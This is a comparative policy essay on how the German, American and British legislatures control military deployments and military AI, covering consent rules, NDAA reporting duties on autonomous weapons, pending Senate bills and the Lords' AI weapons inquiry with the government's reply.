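Parliament has approved the extensions put to it, beginning with Afghanistan in September 2008. Authorisations have no end date, and governments have interpreted them broadly. Parliament voted in 2013 to extend the operation in Mali, and in 2014 the government replaced it with a wider one across five Sahel countries without a new vote. Short strikes, such as the French attack on Syrian chemical weapons sites in April 2018, end before the four-month mark at which a vote is required.

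Britain has no law requiring Parliament's consent before force is used. The government sends forces into action under the royal prerogative, a set of powers that ministers exercise in the name of the Crown. A convention of consulting the Commons developed after March 2003, when Tony Blair asked MPs to approve the invasion of Iraq and they voted for it by 412 to 149. In 2011 the government acknowledged in the Cabinet Manual, its guide to its own procedures, that the Commons should have a chance to debate before ministers commit troops, except in an emergency.

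In August 2013 MPs rejected military action in Syria by 285 votes to 272, and David Cameron dropped the plan although no law obliged him to. Britain's unwritten rule has thus led to an outright refusal, which the German statute never has. British backbenchers' freedom to dissent may matter more here than the legal force of the vote.

The convention has weakened since. In April 2018 Theresa May joined the American and French strikes on Syria while Parliament was in recess, and later told MPs that the need for speed and secrecy had ruled out a vote. Ministers also told the Commons about strikes on the Houthis in Yemen in 2024 and 2025 only after they had happened.

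Remote and embedded operations had already exposed gaps in the convention. In August 2015 an RAF drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria, where MPs had not authorised action. Cameron told them more than two weeks later. British pilots serving with allied forces had also taken part in strikes there. The defence secretary, Michael Fallon, said in 2016 that the convention did not cover personnel embedded in other countries' forces.

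| Rule | Who decides | By when | With what force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: constitution and 2005 Act | The Bundestag | Before the mission, or without delay afterwards in an emergency | Binding, and the constitutional court can review whether consent was necessary |
| United States: War Powers Resolution, 1973 | The president, then Congress | Report within 48 hours, authorisation within 60 days | Binding, but presidents dispute when it applies and can veto an order to stop |
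| France: Article 35 | The executive, then Parliament | Information within three days, vote after four months | Binding after four months, with no vote before then |
| Britain: convention | The government, after a Commons debate | Before action, except in an emergency | Political only |

### Does the German rule cover remote and autonomous weapons?

The Act applies when soldiers take part in armed operations, and AI makes it harder to tell who is taking part in which operation. The constitutional court has not decided a case about AI, so lawyers have to extend its reasoning from cases about radar crews and transport planes.

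Remotely piloted drones are the easiest case. BMVg (2020), a report to the Bundestag on armed drones, says that the constitution treats them like any other weapon and that their deployment needs consent in advance. The Act covers the deployment of forces outside German territory, but the AWACS judgment leaves a government little room to argue that this excludes a crew sitting in Germany. The judges thought it irrelevant where in a joint system the command was located. According to the computer scientists' peace group FIfF, the SPD wanted the control stations to be in the country where the drones were operating, which would avoid the argument.

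The dispute over remote drones is mostly about how much a parliamentary vote would restrain their use. In *Stellungnahme im Rahmen der Anhörung*, evidence to the Bundestag's hearing on armed drones, the international lawyer Marxsen expected politicians to approve missions more readily when no German soldiers would be in danger. Marxsen also thought that allies would probably ask Germany to join in more often, and that drones could patrol a region as a show of force without any troops on the ground. Marxsen acknowledged that nobody could yet measure the effect, but these predictions point to a weakness in prior consent, which works partly because members are afraid of sending soldiers to their deaths.

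Cyber operations only sometimes need parliament's consent. *Cyberoperationen der Bundeswehr* (2022), a paper by the Bundestag's research service, explains that military action in cyberspace follows the same rules as any other and has no separate statute. The government said the same in a published answer to members. Troops who already have a mandate can therefore use cyber tools within its terms. But the research service, citing a study by the Berlin think tank SWP (2020), says that only a fraction of the Bundeswehr's offensive cyber operations would count as taking part in an armed operation. Breaking into a network to read its contents usually would not. According to a 2016 report that the government did not confirm, a Bundeswehr unit entered an Afghan mobile phone company's systems in 2015 to look for information about a kidnapped aid worker.

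Lawyers disagree about where the threshold lies. Many compare the scale and effects of a cyber attack with those of conventional weapons. An operation that killed many people or caused widespread physical destruction would pass this test, but a temporary outage or the deletion of data normally would not. But they developed the comparison mainly to decide when a state has suffered an armed attack and may defend itself, and the threshold for consulting parliament could well be lower. The Federal Constitutional Court said in 2015 that even a minor deployment may need a vote. Under the AWACS reasoning, soldiers who steal data that immediately guides an air strike are taking part in the strike.

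The research service has not revised its account. *Verfassungsrechtlicher Rahmen staatlicher Cyberabwehr* (2026), which it wrote after the government introduced a cybersecurity bill in June 2026, still refers readers to the 2022 paper on parliament's role in military cyber operations.

The hardest case is an autonomous weapon launched from Germany. Suppose the Bundeswehr sends a long-range drone abroad, where it finds and attacks a target without further orders. No soldier leaves the country or chooses the target, so a government that wanted to avoid a vote could argue that the Act, read literally, does not apply.

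The case for requiring consent is stronger. The Federal Constitutional Court treats "deployment of armed forces" as a constitutional term that an ordinary statute cannot bindingly define, so the consent rule may cover cases that the Act's wording leaves out. A soldier still activates the drone, much as an officer gives an order to fire. The judges also justified the consent rule by the danger of harm to German soldiers and the danger of escalation into a larger war. An autonomous drone keeps soldiers out of danger but does not prevent escalation, and could make it more likely if it attacked the wrong target.

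The timing of the vote is more open to dispute. Members would have to consent before the launch of a drone with one target. The AWACS judgment suggests they would also have to vote before anyone activates loitering munitions that wait on standby and attack any radar that switches on, because the later attack needs no further decision.

Peacetime stationing makes it harder to identify when a mandate is needed. Germany is building up a brigade in Lithuania without one, because the government regards this as ordinary alliance service. If tension with Russia rose, ministers and members of parliament could easily disagree about when fighting became a concrete expectation, and any automated defences might already be running by then. The Act does not affect the Basic Law's separate procedure for an attack on Germany itself.

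AI targeting inside a NATO headquarters raises the opposite difficulty, because many soldiers are involved but they are far from the fighting. In 2025 NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System for its operations command, which is based in Belgium and has German officers on its staff. One of them might review the software's proposed targets for a war that Germany has not agreed to join. By the AWACS reasoning, this officer is probably involved in an armed operation, perhaps more directly than a radar operator. The simplified procedure would suit this case well because it covers individual soldiers serving in NATO operations.

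German governments have taken a narrower view of when a mandate is needed. Germany stayed out of NATO's air campaign in Libya in 2011, but the government acknowledged that German officers in NATO staffs were helping to select targets and said this needed no mandate. AI could widen the disagreement. An officer who adjusts how targeting software ranks targets may influence hundreds of strikes without reviewing any of them, and nobody has settled whether that is closer to directing fire or to maintaining equipment.

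### Whether consent makes Germany an unreliable ally

Critics say that consent is slow and that allies cannot depend on a country whose parliament may refuse. The Humanistische Union, a German civil liberties group, describes growing criticism of the rule on both grounds in *20 Jahre Auslandseinsätze der Bundeswehr*. The worry about dependability is reasonable where countries share equipment, because allies who rely on German crews for radar aircraft also rely on the Bundestag. When NATO intervened in Libya in March 2011, Germany withdrew its AWACS crews from operations in the Mediterranean, and others had to fill the gaps.

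In 2014 the Bundestag set up a commission under Volker Rühe, a former Christian Democratic defence minister, to reconcile its rights with closer military cooperation. The Greens and the Left Party refused to take part. The Rühe Commission's June 2015 report proposed keeping prior consent but clarifying what counts as a deployment, so that service in standing multinational headquarters would not normally need a vote. It also proposed that the government report every year on the shared capabilities that allies depend on, so that members of parliament would know before a crisis how a refusal would affect those allies.

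A bill based on this work reached the Bundestag but never became law. In evidence to a committee, *Stellungnahme zur Vorbereitung der Sachverständigenanhörung*, the constitutional lawyer Sauer (2016) objected that two of the bill's provisions would make the consent requirement narrower than the constitutional court had laid down. Another lawyer stressed in evidence to the same committee, published by the Bundestag, that the requirement comes directly from the constitution, which implies that an ordinary law cannot narrow it. *Für eine Stärkung des Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetzes*, by a commission at the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, argues for strengthening the Act. It points out that the court's 2009 judgment on the EU's Lisbon Treaty placed the consent rule in the core of the constitution that European integration cannot alter.

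The Bundestag's record is a good answer to the charge that requiring its consent is slow. In December 2001 it approved troops for Afghanistan two days after the UN Security Council authorised the force. In December 2015 it voted on the Syria mission three days after receiving the request. By the time the Rühe Commission reported, the Bundestag had voted on well over a hundred mandates and extensions and refused none. The government, not the Bundestag, decided to keep out of the Libyan campaign in 2011. The constitutional court has also argued that a vote beforehand does less harm to an alliance than withdrawing soldiers later.

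Even three days would be too long, though, if Germany had to decide whether to join an allied operation that would be over in two.

The same record is open to a different criticism, that the Bundestag hardly controls anything. Marxsen points out that most members support the government, so refusing a mandate would mean openly contradicting ministers they want to keep in office. Pressure from allies can also outweigh legal doubts. The Bundestag approved the 2015 Syria mission, which in Marxsen's view breached the international ban on the use of force, though other lawyers disagree. The constitutional court normally cannot correct such a decision. It can rule on whether the government respected the Bundestag's right to vote, but in 2019 it dismissed a complaint about the legality of the Syria mission. The following year a Bundestag committee recommended rejecting a bill to allow such reviews.

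Defenders of consent reply that its main effect comes before the vote. In November 2001 Schröder had to tie the deployment for the American-led war on terrorism to a vote of confidence to bring coalition rebels into line, and he won by only two votes more than he needed. A chancellor who has been through that is likely to ask for less next time. This probably explains some of the caution in German mandates, but nobody can say how much because discarded proposals rarely become public.

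Limits on means can also fail once German information reaches allies. In 2017 German media reported that a Bundeswehr aircraft had photographed a school building near Raqqa in Syria shortly before coalition aircraft bombed it, killing dozens of civilians sheltering there. The mandate kept German aircraft from dropping bombs, but it did not control what allies did with German pictures. A targeting platform that merges images from many countries would make it harder for members of parliament to find out whether German pictures had led to a strike.

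## The case for rules and reports written into law: the US Congress

The US Congress tries to settle how soldiers will use their software day to day through its yearly defence law, the NDAA, which can set out how the Pentagon must test a weapon, who must approve it and what legislators must hear about it afterwards. A vote on a mission, like those in the Bundestag, does little to settle such questions. Supporters of the US approach want legislators to set conditions in advance and check whether the armed forces meet them, while commanders run the operations.

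A law can cover things that the German budget committee's veto misses, such as cheap software updates, because it can apply to a weapon at any price. It still applies after the Pentagon has signed the contract, and Congress can tighten it the following year. Presidents also find the NDAA hard to veto because it covers so much else, from military pay to new barracks. Trump vetoed it in December 2020, and both houses overrode the veto by New Year's Day.

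But Congress relies on the Pentagon both to follow the rules and to report truthfully on whether it has. The case for this kind of control therefore depends on whether the reports arrive and members act on them.

### From committee bill to signature

The work starts with the president's budget. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), Trump sent the supporting documents for the 2027 fiscal year on 3 April 2026. On 26 May the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, Mike Rogers, and its senior Democrat, Adam Smith, released draft provisions. According to the committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources*, seven subcommittees each write part of the bill, including one on cyber, information technology and innovation. The chair proposes a draft of the whole bill, the full committee amends it, and the Rules Committee decides which further amendments the House may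 vote on.

The Senate's committee does the same work in parallel, mostly behind closed doors. The two chambers must then agree on a single text. In recent years the leaders of the two armed services committees have usually negotiated it themselves, instead of using the conference committee that textbooks describe. They did so for the 2022, 2023, 2025 and 2026 laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. They published the 2026 agreement on 8 December 2025, as an amendment to an unrelated bill, and Trump signed it ten days later. The text runs to more than 3,000 pages and passed the House by 312 to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

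Very few members can have read it all in ten days. The chair and the senior minority member of each committee, four people in all, therefore have great influence over which AI provisions survive. A senator or representative who cares about autonomous weapons needs at least one of them as an ally.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Congress built its first reporting duties on autonomous weapons around Directive 3000.09, a policy the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires a special review for most of them. In that review, senior officials, including the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve a weapon before formal development and again before fielding.

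Operator-guided missiles are exempt from the review because a person has chosen the target. Some supervised defences are also exempt, such as guns that protect a ship from incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for an urgent military need, but the weapon still needs a legal review.

The directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no clear definition. American diplomats defended its vagueness at the 2018 UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. They argued that the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation, since a sailor facing a missile has seconds to decide and an officer planning a raid may have days. This argument is reasonable up to a point, but the vagueness also makes it hard for anyone outside the Pentagon to show that an official has broken the rule.

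The directive also mostly leaves out decision-support systems. The Maven platform does not go through the senior review, however many targets it proposes, because its users select and approve them.

### Three duties to report

Congress has added one reporting duty on autonomous weapons to each of the last three defence laws.

The first came in the 2024 law, signed in December 2023. Under section 251, the secretary must notify the congressional defence committees (the armed services committees and the appropriators of both houses) within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, describe the change and explain the reasons for it. The directive is public, so members gain mainly the explanation. They could still learn of a much looser policy a month after it took effect. In the summer of 2026, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) still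 described the 2023 version as in force, so the Pentagon has probably had no important change to report. The duty may have discouraged officials from rewriting the policy, but there is no way to tell.

The second duty goes further because it concerns actual weapons. Section 1066 of the 2025 law requires a yearly report to the same committees, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems. The first should have reached them around the end of 2025. No public version seems to exist, and the Pentagon has obvious reasons to classify a list of its newest weapons. Voters cannot tell whether the report arrived on time or prompted sharp questions in closed session, and neither can most members of Congress, because they do not sit on the four committees.

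Section 1061 of the 2026 law added a duty to report on waivers. This was a sensible next step, because a waiver is the easiest way around the directive, and a deputy secretary could otherwise grant one without anyone outside the department knowing. Congress still has no say in whether a waiver is granted. The provision is easy to overlook, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes 34 provisions of the law without mentioning it.

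There is no public evidence that any of these three duties has stopped or changed a weapon. That counts weakly against them, since the oldest is only three years old and the other two deal with matters the Pentagon would keep secret anyway. Reports can also help later legislators set limits. Members need to know what the armed forces already have, and staff who have read two years of lists will write better limits.

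A bigger weakness is that the reports cover only autonomous weapons, while the American forces' best-known use of AI in combat has been decision support. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), an article in the American law and security forum Just Security, gives an example from June 2026. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said in a sworn statement that a government version of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had contributed to work in Maven during the war on Iran. That work helped the forces send "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". The statement became public because of a lawsuit against xAI, and none of the three reporting duties would have required the disclosure.

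Congress can restrict Pentagon spending until it receives the information it has asked for. The 2026 law limits spending on Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's programme for linking sensors, commanders and weapons, until the defence secretary provides a framework for guiding its investments and measuring progress. The same law withheld a quarter of the secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon gave the armed services committees unedited video of its strikes on boats accused of carrying drugs. The reports on autonomous weapons do not appear to carry a similar funding condition, and adding one would be a simple way to find out whether anyone considers them important.

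### The model assessment framework and the AI Futures Steering Committee

Section 1533 of the 2026 law also requires the secretary to set up a team from across the Pentagon to assess AI models. According to the Congressional Research Service, the team must write a common framework for developing and buying AI, with standards for performance, testing procedures, security requirements and a check against the Pentagon's ethical principles. The framework could cover much of what the directive leaves out, such as language models that summarise intelligence. These models are not weapons, but an officer may rely on their summaries when deciding whether to bomb a building.

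Congress gave the team until June 2027 to produce the framework, about eighteen months after the law took effect. By then suppliers will have replaced most of the models now in use, so the framework will work only if officials can use it to test later models. The Pentagon will also be evaluating its own work. The law requires standards but does not specify how good a model has to be, and a department in a hurry to adopt AI may set them low.

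Section 1535 creates an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials to shape the department's strategy for advanced AI, study the technology's development and effects, and work out what resources will be needed. Its report to Congress is due at the end of January 2027. The committee is a planning body with no power over any particular system, but its officials must put their expectations in writing, and members of Congress can later compare these with what the department did.

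Section 1532 of the same law bans the Pentagon outright from buying or using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and from several hostile countries. Congress evidently agrees more easily on where the armed forces may get AI than on how they may use it.

### Five senators' bills

That began to change in 2026. In February the *Wall Street Journal* reported that American forces had used Anthropic's chatbot Claude in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The same month, the company's dispute with the Pentagon over safeguards became public and the war on Iran began. Before the Senate committee started work on the defence bill, several senators, nearly all of them Democrats, introduced their own bills on military AI.

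Just Security compares the bills section by section. The table summarises the five main ones.

| Bill | Sponsor | Main method | Testing and human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Chris Coons and Jack Reed | Certification of autonomous weapons that use AI | Tests throughout a system's life; more human judgment where the risk to life is greater |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Adam Schiff | A clear chain of command for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Tests in realistic conditions with civilians present; operators must be able to shut a system down |
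| AI Guardrails Act | Elissa Slotkin | Bans on particular uses | Error rates no higher than those of trained human operators |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Kirsten Gillibrand | Oversight of how the forces deploy, secure and use AI | Tests throughout a system's life; people must review uncertain or unusual outputs |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Mark Kelly | Design rules that preserve human judgment | Training and design features that help commanders understand a weapon |

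Kelly also introduced a sixth bill with a Republican, Tom Cotton. It would make the Pentagon study how working with AI affects soldiers' skills, which jobs it affects most, and when it makes people better or worse at them. The other bills mostly ignore the danger that analysts who spend five years approving a machine's suggestions may no longer be able to find a mistake in one.

Slotkin's error-rate rule is the clearest of these provisions because it is easy to tell when a system fails it. A system with Maven's early test results would have failed. Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow.

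The rule needs two additions to work well. It should address test conditions, because a model that beats people in a clear desert may do much worse than they do in a snowbound town. Schiff's requirement for realistic tests with civilians present would cover some of this. The rule should also account for scale. Maven reportedly let American forces process ten times as many targets in a day as before. If people and software are both wrong about one target in twenty, going from a hundred targets to a thousand raises the number of mistakes from five to fifty. Forces could then hit ten times as many wrong places even though the software meets Slotkin's standard.

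Schiff's bill is probably the best on how the armed forces buy AI. It would require testing however a system is bought, so the Pentagon could not avoid it by buying a subscription or an upgrade. It would also make operators judge whether an output complies with American and international law, while the other bills focus mostly on technical skill.

The bills also provide for records, incident reports and regular reviews, which would give Congress better information than a list of approved weapons. But most of the bills rely mainly on a person making the final judgment, and that person may not have enough time and knowledge to make it.

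### The Senate committee's text

The Senate Armed Services Committee used two of these bills in its draft of the 2027 defence law, although most bills introduced by individual senators go no further. The committee finished its work on 10 June, two days after Coons and Reed had introduced their bill. It probably moved so quickly because Reed is its senior Democrat and so one of the four people who negotiate the final text. According to the Arms Control Association, the Republican majority accepted the Coons and Reed language into the basic text of the defence bill, along with substantial parts of the bill that Kelly had written with Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

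Sections 1647 and 1653 contain the main provisions. Personnel would have to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", as the directive already requires, and the Pentagon would have to design and use its systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's aim as keeping humans in authority over lethal force.

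Responsibility is weaker than control, because a commander can be responsible for a mistake that nobody present could have prevented. The committee's text deals with this partly by requiring that people be able to supervise a system, intervene, stop it, and take over manually if it fails. The system must give them enough data to follow what it is doing and keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The text also sorts AI into two tiers of risk, which resembles the sliding scale of human judgment in the Coons and Reed bill.

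Other parts would write into law the review that Directive 3000.09 requires, so a future secretary could not abolish it without Congress. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that systems work in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, although the president's budget would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. A new repository would collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Airlines have learned a great deal from near misses because they are far more common than crashes, and the same is probably true of targeting software. But the repository would help Congress only if its committees could consult it.

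The text also bans the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties proposed such a ban in 2023, and the 2025 defence law already stated a policy of keeping people in charge of nuclear decisions. The ban is firmer than that policy, but it covers only the last step. Gillibrand also wanted to forbid the use of AI in choosing nuclear targets, but the committee left that out, so a president with ten minutes to decide could still be working from a list of targets compiled by software.

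In return, Republicans got language in the same text urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, and a provision elsewhere in the bill that would create a command for robotics and autonomous systems. The Arms Control Association says the text largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of these weapons. The text is also vaguer than the other Democratic bills about protecting Americans from surveillance. It will disappoint anyone who wanted Congress to slow the adoption of autonomous weapons, but a framework that both parties can accept is more likely to last than one that needs a Democratic majority.

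The House bill came from a committee that also tends to compromise. The committee Democrats' *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary* presents the committee's version as bipartisan work that would help the services field new capabilities faster while Congress keeps its oversight of the department. But the House voted on its own bill, so the Senate committee's rules on human responsibility still need the agreement of the House's negotiators.

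### Undefined terms, early targeting and waivers

Critics who support regulation make three main complaints about the 2026 proposals. The first, made by Just Security, is that none of the bills fully defines meaningful human control, although nearly all depend on something like it. This matters because even an operator who approves a target in ten seconds has exercised some judgment.

Kelly's bill comes closest to an answer because it explains ultimate human responsibility by setting out what commanders and operators must be able to do, including understanding the situation in which they use the weapon. Supporters of the Senate text can make a similar case for its list of requirements. They can also fairly argue that Congress should not write one definition to cover both a ship's missile defences and a planned strike on a city, and that technical definitions go out of date.

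Congress could be more precise by regulating time and staffing, without defining "appropriate levels". Suppose a law required an officer to spend at least thirty minutes on each planned target. Two thousand targets would need a thousand hours of review. Over 96 hours, this is about ten officers at any moment, or some thirty in eight-hour shifts, which the American forces could easily staff. A minimum would not make sense for defence against incoming missiles, and a bored officer could let the half-hour pass without reading anything. But it would be much easier to check than "appropriate levels", because an inspector could compare the number of strikes with the number of reviewers.

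The second complaint is that the proposals concentrate on the moment of attack. An officer usually approves a strike at the end of a long process, after analysts and software have collected images, identified a building, guessed who uses it and estimated how many civilians are nearby. If the software made an error early on, the officer may not catch it. Just Security argues that Congress should judge these systems by how well they help people notice civilians, as well as by their accuracy. It also argues that the rules should fit the Pentagon's existing procedures for preventing and investigating civilian harm.

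The proposals partly address this. Gillibrand's bill would send doubtful outputs to a person for further review, and the Senate text would require records of target selection, which would let investigators trace a mistake to its source. But records help mostly after a strike. The proposals contain little about who must check the underlying evidence beforehand, which is probably their most serious gap for decision-support systems.

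Building on the existing procedures also has a drawback, because the Trump administration has cut them back heavily. Congress had written a centre for civilian protection into law in December 2022, but that did not prevent the cuts. American courts seldom hear complaints that the Pentagon has neglected such a duty, because few people can show that the neglect harmed them personally in a way the courts recognise. Congress therefore usually has to enforce its own rules, and its most effective method is to forbid spending. Officials who defy a spending ban break federal law, and careful officials take that seriously. A ban on funding an attack drone that lacks a working off switch would be stronger than an instruction to design the switch.

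The third complaint is that waivers can be very broad. The secretary may waive the ban on DeepSeek, case by case, for research, training and evaluation, or for military activities that support national security functions such as counterterrorism. Lawyers could argue that much of the Pentagon's work falls into the last category. Directive 3000.09 has an exception for urgent military need, which could cover almost any need in a long war.

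A defender of waivers would reply that if a rule has no exceptions, commanders will ignore it in the first emergency or Congress will repeal it in a hurry. The reporting requirement is meant to show members whether waivers have become routine. This is a fair defence if somebody acts on the reports, but members of the president's party may not want to.

Germany's rule for emergency deployments is stricter, because a mission must end if the Bundestag refuses its consent afterwards. Congress could adopt part of this rule by making each waiver expire after, say, 90 days unless the secretary explains to the defence committees why it is still needed. It could go further and require a vote for each renewal, but the history of the War Powers Resolution suggests that officials would soon argue that a particular weapon had never needed a waiver.

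### The 2027 bill in December 2026

Congress has had unusual difficulty with the 2027 bill. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes public disagreements and frustration between Congress and the Pentagon over the previous year. The House passed its version on 22 July by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Democrats voted overwhelmingly against it because of the war on Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version for the same reason the week before. House Republicans had also arranged to attach a bill tightening voter identity checks, which Senate Republican leaders said they lacked the votes to pass.

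By mid-October the House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had not moved beyond committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. That month the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argued in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* that the final law should contain strong safeguards. By then the Democrats had more reason to see the bill as a way to limit the president.

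The Democrats won the House in November's midterm elections and take control in January, so the current Congress has a few weeks to finish its work. On 3 December the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards combining the defence bill with a temporary measure to keep the government open after 11 December. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, quote him saying that the defence bill "has come together" well enough to pass if it is combined with another bill. He hoped to publish a text that weekend. Senators were also negotiating limits on money for the war on Iran, but the president or House Republicans might not accept them.

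None of the AI provisions was certain to become law at that point, because the negotiators had not published their compromise. The Senate committee's framework had the best prospects, since Reed helped write it and the committee's Republicans accepted it. The nuclear launch ban was probably the safest part, as it required little change from the Pentagon and had had support in both parties since 2023. The detailed duties on testing and records were more likely to be dropped, because the department would have to change how it works. Provisions the committee left out, such as Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting, had much less chance, because the negotiators work mainly from the two chambers' texts.

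Congress has passed a defence authorisation law every year for more than sixty years, often in the last days of December. If it does not pass one this time, the bill lapses when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and the committees will have to start again under a Democratic House. The three reporting duties would stay in force because they are set out in earlier laws. The next yearly report on autonomous weapons is due in the same few weeks.

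## The case for inquiry and persuasion: committees of the British Parliament

A British government usually has a majority in the House of Commons, so Parliament can rarely impose either of the controls that Germany and the United States rely on. Ministers can sign a defence contract of any size without a vote on it, and the convention of consulting MPs before military action does not cover buying weapons or software. Ministers can also normally defeat attempts to write rules for military AI into law. Members who want to influence ministers work mostly through select committees, which are small cross-party groups that take evidence in public, publish their findings and get a written reply from the government.

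Supporters of this approach point to its breadth, as well as the care that ministers may take when they expect public questions. A committee can look at anything its remit covers, and could spend a year on a piece of targeting software however little it cost. The obvious objection is that the government can carry on as before, and often does.

### Witnesses, papers and replies

The Commons Defence Committee has eleven members and examines the Ministry of Defence's spending, administration and policy. Its powers come mainly from the Commons' Standing Order 152, which lets it send for people and papers. Most witnesses come when invited. The committee can summon those who refuse, but the Commons has no practical way to punish anyone who ignores a summons. Dominic Cummings, who ran the campaign to leave the EU, refused to appear before another committee in 2018. The Commons admonished him in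 April 2019, and he became the prime minister's chief adviser that July.

Committees cannot order ministers to attend, because they have no such power over MPs or peers. Ministers come by convention and because refusing would look bad. Civil servants and officers speak on their minister's behalf, and under government guidance the minister decides which of them to send.

A committee cannot force a secretary of state to hand over documents, but the whole House of Commons can, by passing a "humble address", a motion that formally asks the monarch to have ministers produce them. An opposition party can win such a vote only if government backbenchers support it or the government would rather give way than be seen to resist.

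The government has undertaken to reply to committees within about two months, and it mostly does. For example, the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *First Special Report* (2026) records a reply on 1 June to findings the committee had published on 27 March. The government has to reply, but ministers are free to reject every recommendation.

### What the Lords committee asked for

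The House of Lords set up a committee on AI in weapon systems in January 2023, at the suggestion of the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones. *Proceed with caution* (2023), by Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that gave evidence to the inquiry, reports that the committee heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions. The chair, Lord Lisvane, had been the most senior official of the House of Commons. The members listed in the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) include a former defence secretary, a former head of the armed forces and the Bishop of Coventry. The witnesses at that session included Palantir's director of privacy and civil liberties.

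Drone Wars UK called the committee a product of the political and military establishment. This made its conclusions harder to dismiss, since Lord Houghton, who had run the armed forces, could hardly be called hostile to them. The committee's report, *Proceed with Caution*, published on 1 December 2023, accepted that AI could make weapons faster and more accurate and might reduce casualties, but found that the ministry had not kept its promise to be "ambitious, safe and responsible".

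International law requires states to check that any new weapon is lawful, a process called an Article 36 review. The peers recommended that the government show Parliament that these reviews could handle weapons that keep learning after deployment, and that it set thresholds for when an update requires a new review. These thresholds would depend on what an update does rather than what it costs, so they could cover the cheap software updates that Germany's budget committee never sees.

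### The government's reply to the Lords

The government answered in February 2024. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Government Response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) addresses each of the committee's 36 conclusions and recommendations. In about two dozen of them, the committee asked the government to do something. In the table, "deflected" means ministers gave a sympathetic answer or described existing work without agreeing to what the committee asked for.

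| What the peers wanted | The government's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Working definitions of fully and partially autonomous weapons | No official definition "at this time" | Refused |
| A new international agreement on autonomous weapons, soon | Existing law is enough; UN talks should continue | Refused in substance |
| British leadership towards a ban on AI in nuclear command and control | Humans will keep political control of British nuclear weapons | Deflected |
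| Yearly figures for defence spending on AI | Costs are hard to separate; the ministry is exploring solutions | Deflected |
| Proof to Parliament that legal reviews work for learning weapons, with thresholds for a new one | A new review after "material changes"; no thresholds | Deflected |
| Time and information for Parliament to examine policy | Agreement in principle; no promise of time | Deflected |
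| Engagement with the public | Defence does not usually consult the public at large | Deflected |
| A wider remit for the ministry's AI ethics panel | The remit already covers conflict and autonomous weapons | Deflected |
| An independent committee to overhaul AI procurement | The ministry will consider outside expertise | Deflected |
| Better pay or secondments to attract specialists | The ministry is exploring allowances and exchanges | Deflected |
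| Human control at every stage, and compliance with the law of war | Agreement; this is already policy | Accepted, nothing new |
| Protection against enemy AI, drones and escalation | Work is under way | Accepted, nothing new |
| Ethical principles put into practice at home | Agreement; detailed rules will follow shortly | Accepted, already planned |
| Operators who understand a system and can override it | Agreement, though operators need less knowledge than engineers | Accepted |
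| Application of the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety to defence | The ministry will look at ways to apply it more explicitly | Accepted in principle |
| Standards for testing | The ministry will review and update existing ones | Accepted in part |
| Better data, with independent certification where appropriate | Support for better data; no promise of independent certification | Accepted in part |
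| Comparison of AI weapons with human-operated ones | Some research, but the priority is people and machines together | Accepted in part |
| Publication of the ethics panel's papers and a yearly report | Minutes, membership and terms shortly; options for regular reports | Mostly accepted |

The government's refusal to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons matters most. The peers argued that without one Britain could neither make sensible policy nor take a full part in international talks. Their proposed definition of a fully autonomous weapon was close to the usual one but covered only lethal force. They defined a partially autonomous weapon as one with some autonomy in functions such as identifying or engaging targets.

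Ministers gave two main reasons for refusing to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons. The first was that campaigners would treat any such definition as the starting point for a ban, which would threaten British interests while Russia was fighting in Ukraine. The second was that the proposed definitions describe what a weapon could do and ignore the controls on it, so a ban based on them could cover a system that its users never allow to act alone.

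The second reason is stronger, because the partially autonomous category includes many missile defences that navies have used for decades. The first is weaker because the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has contained a definition since 2012, and the United States has not had to accept a ban as a result. Ministers' refusal to define autonomous weapons also makes oversight harder, because an MP who asks how many Britain owns cannot get a useful answer.

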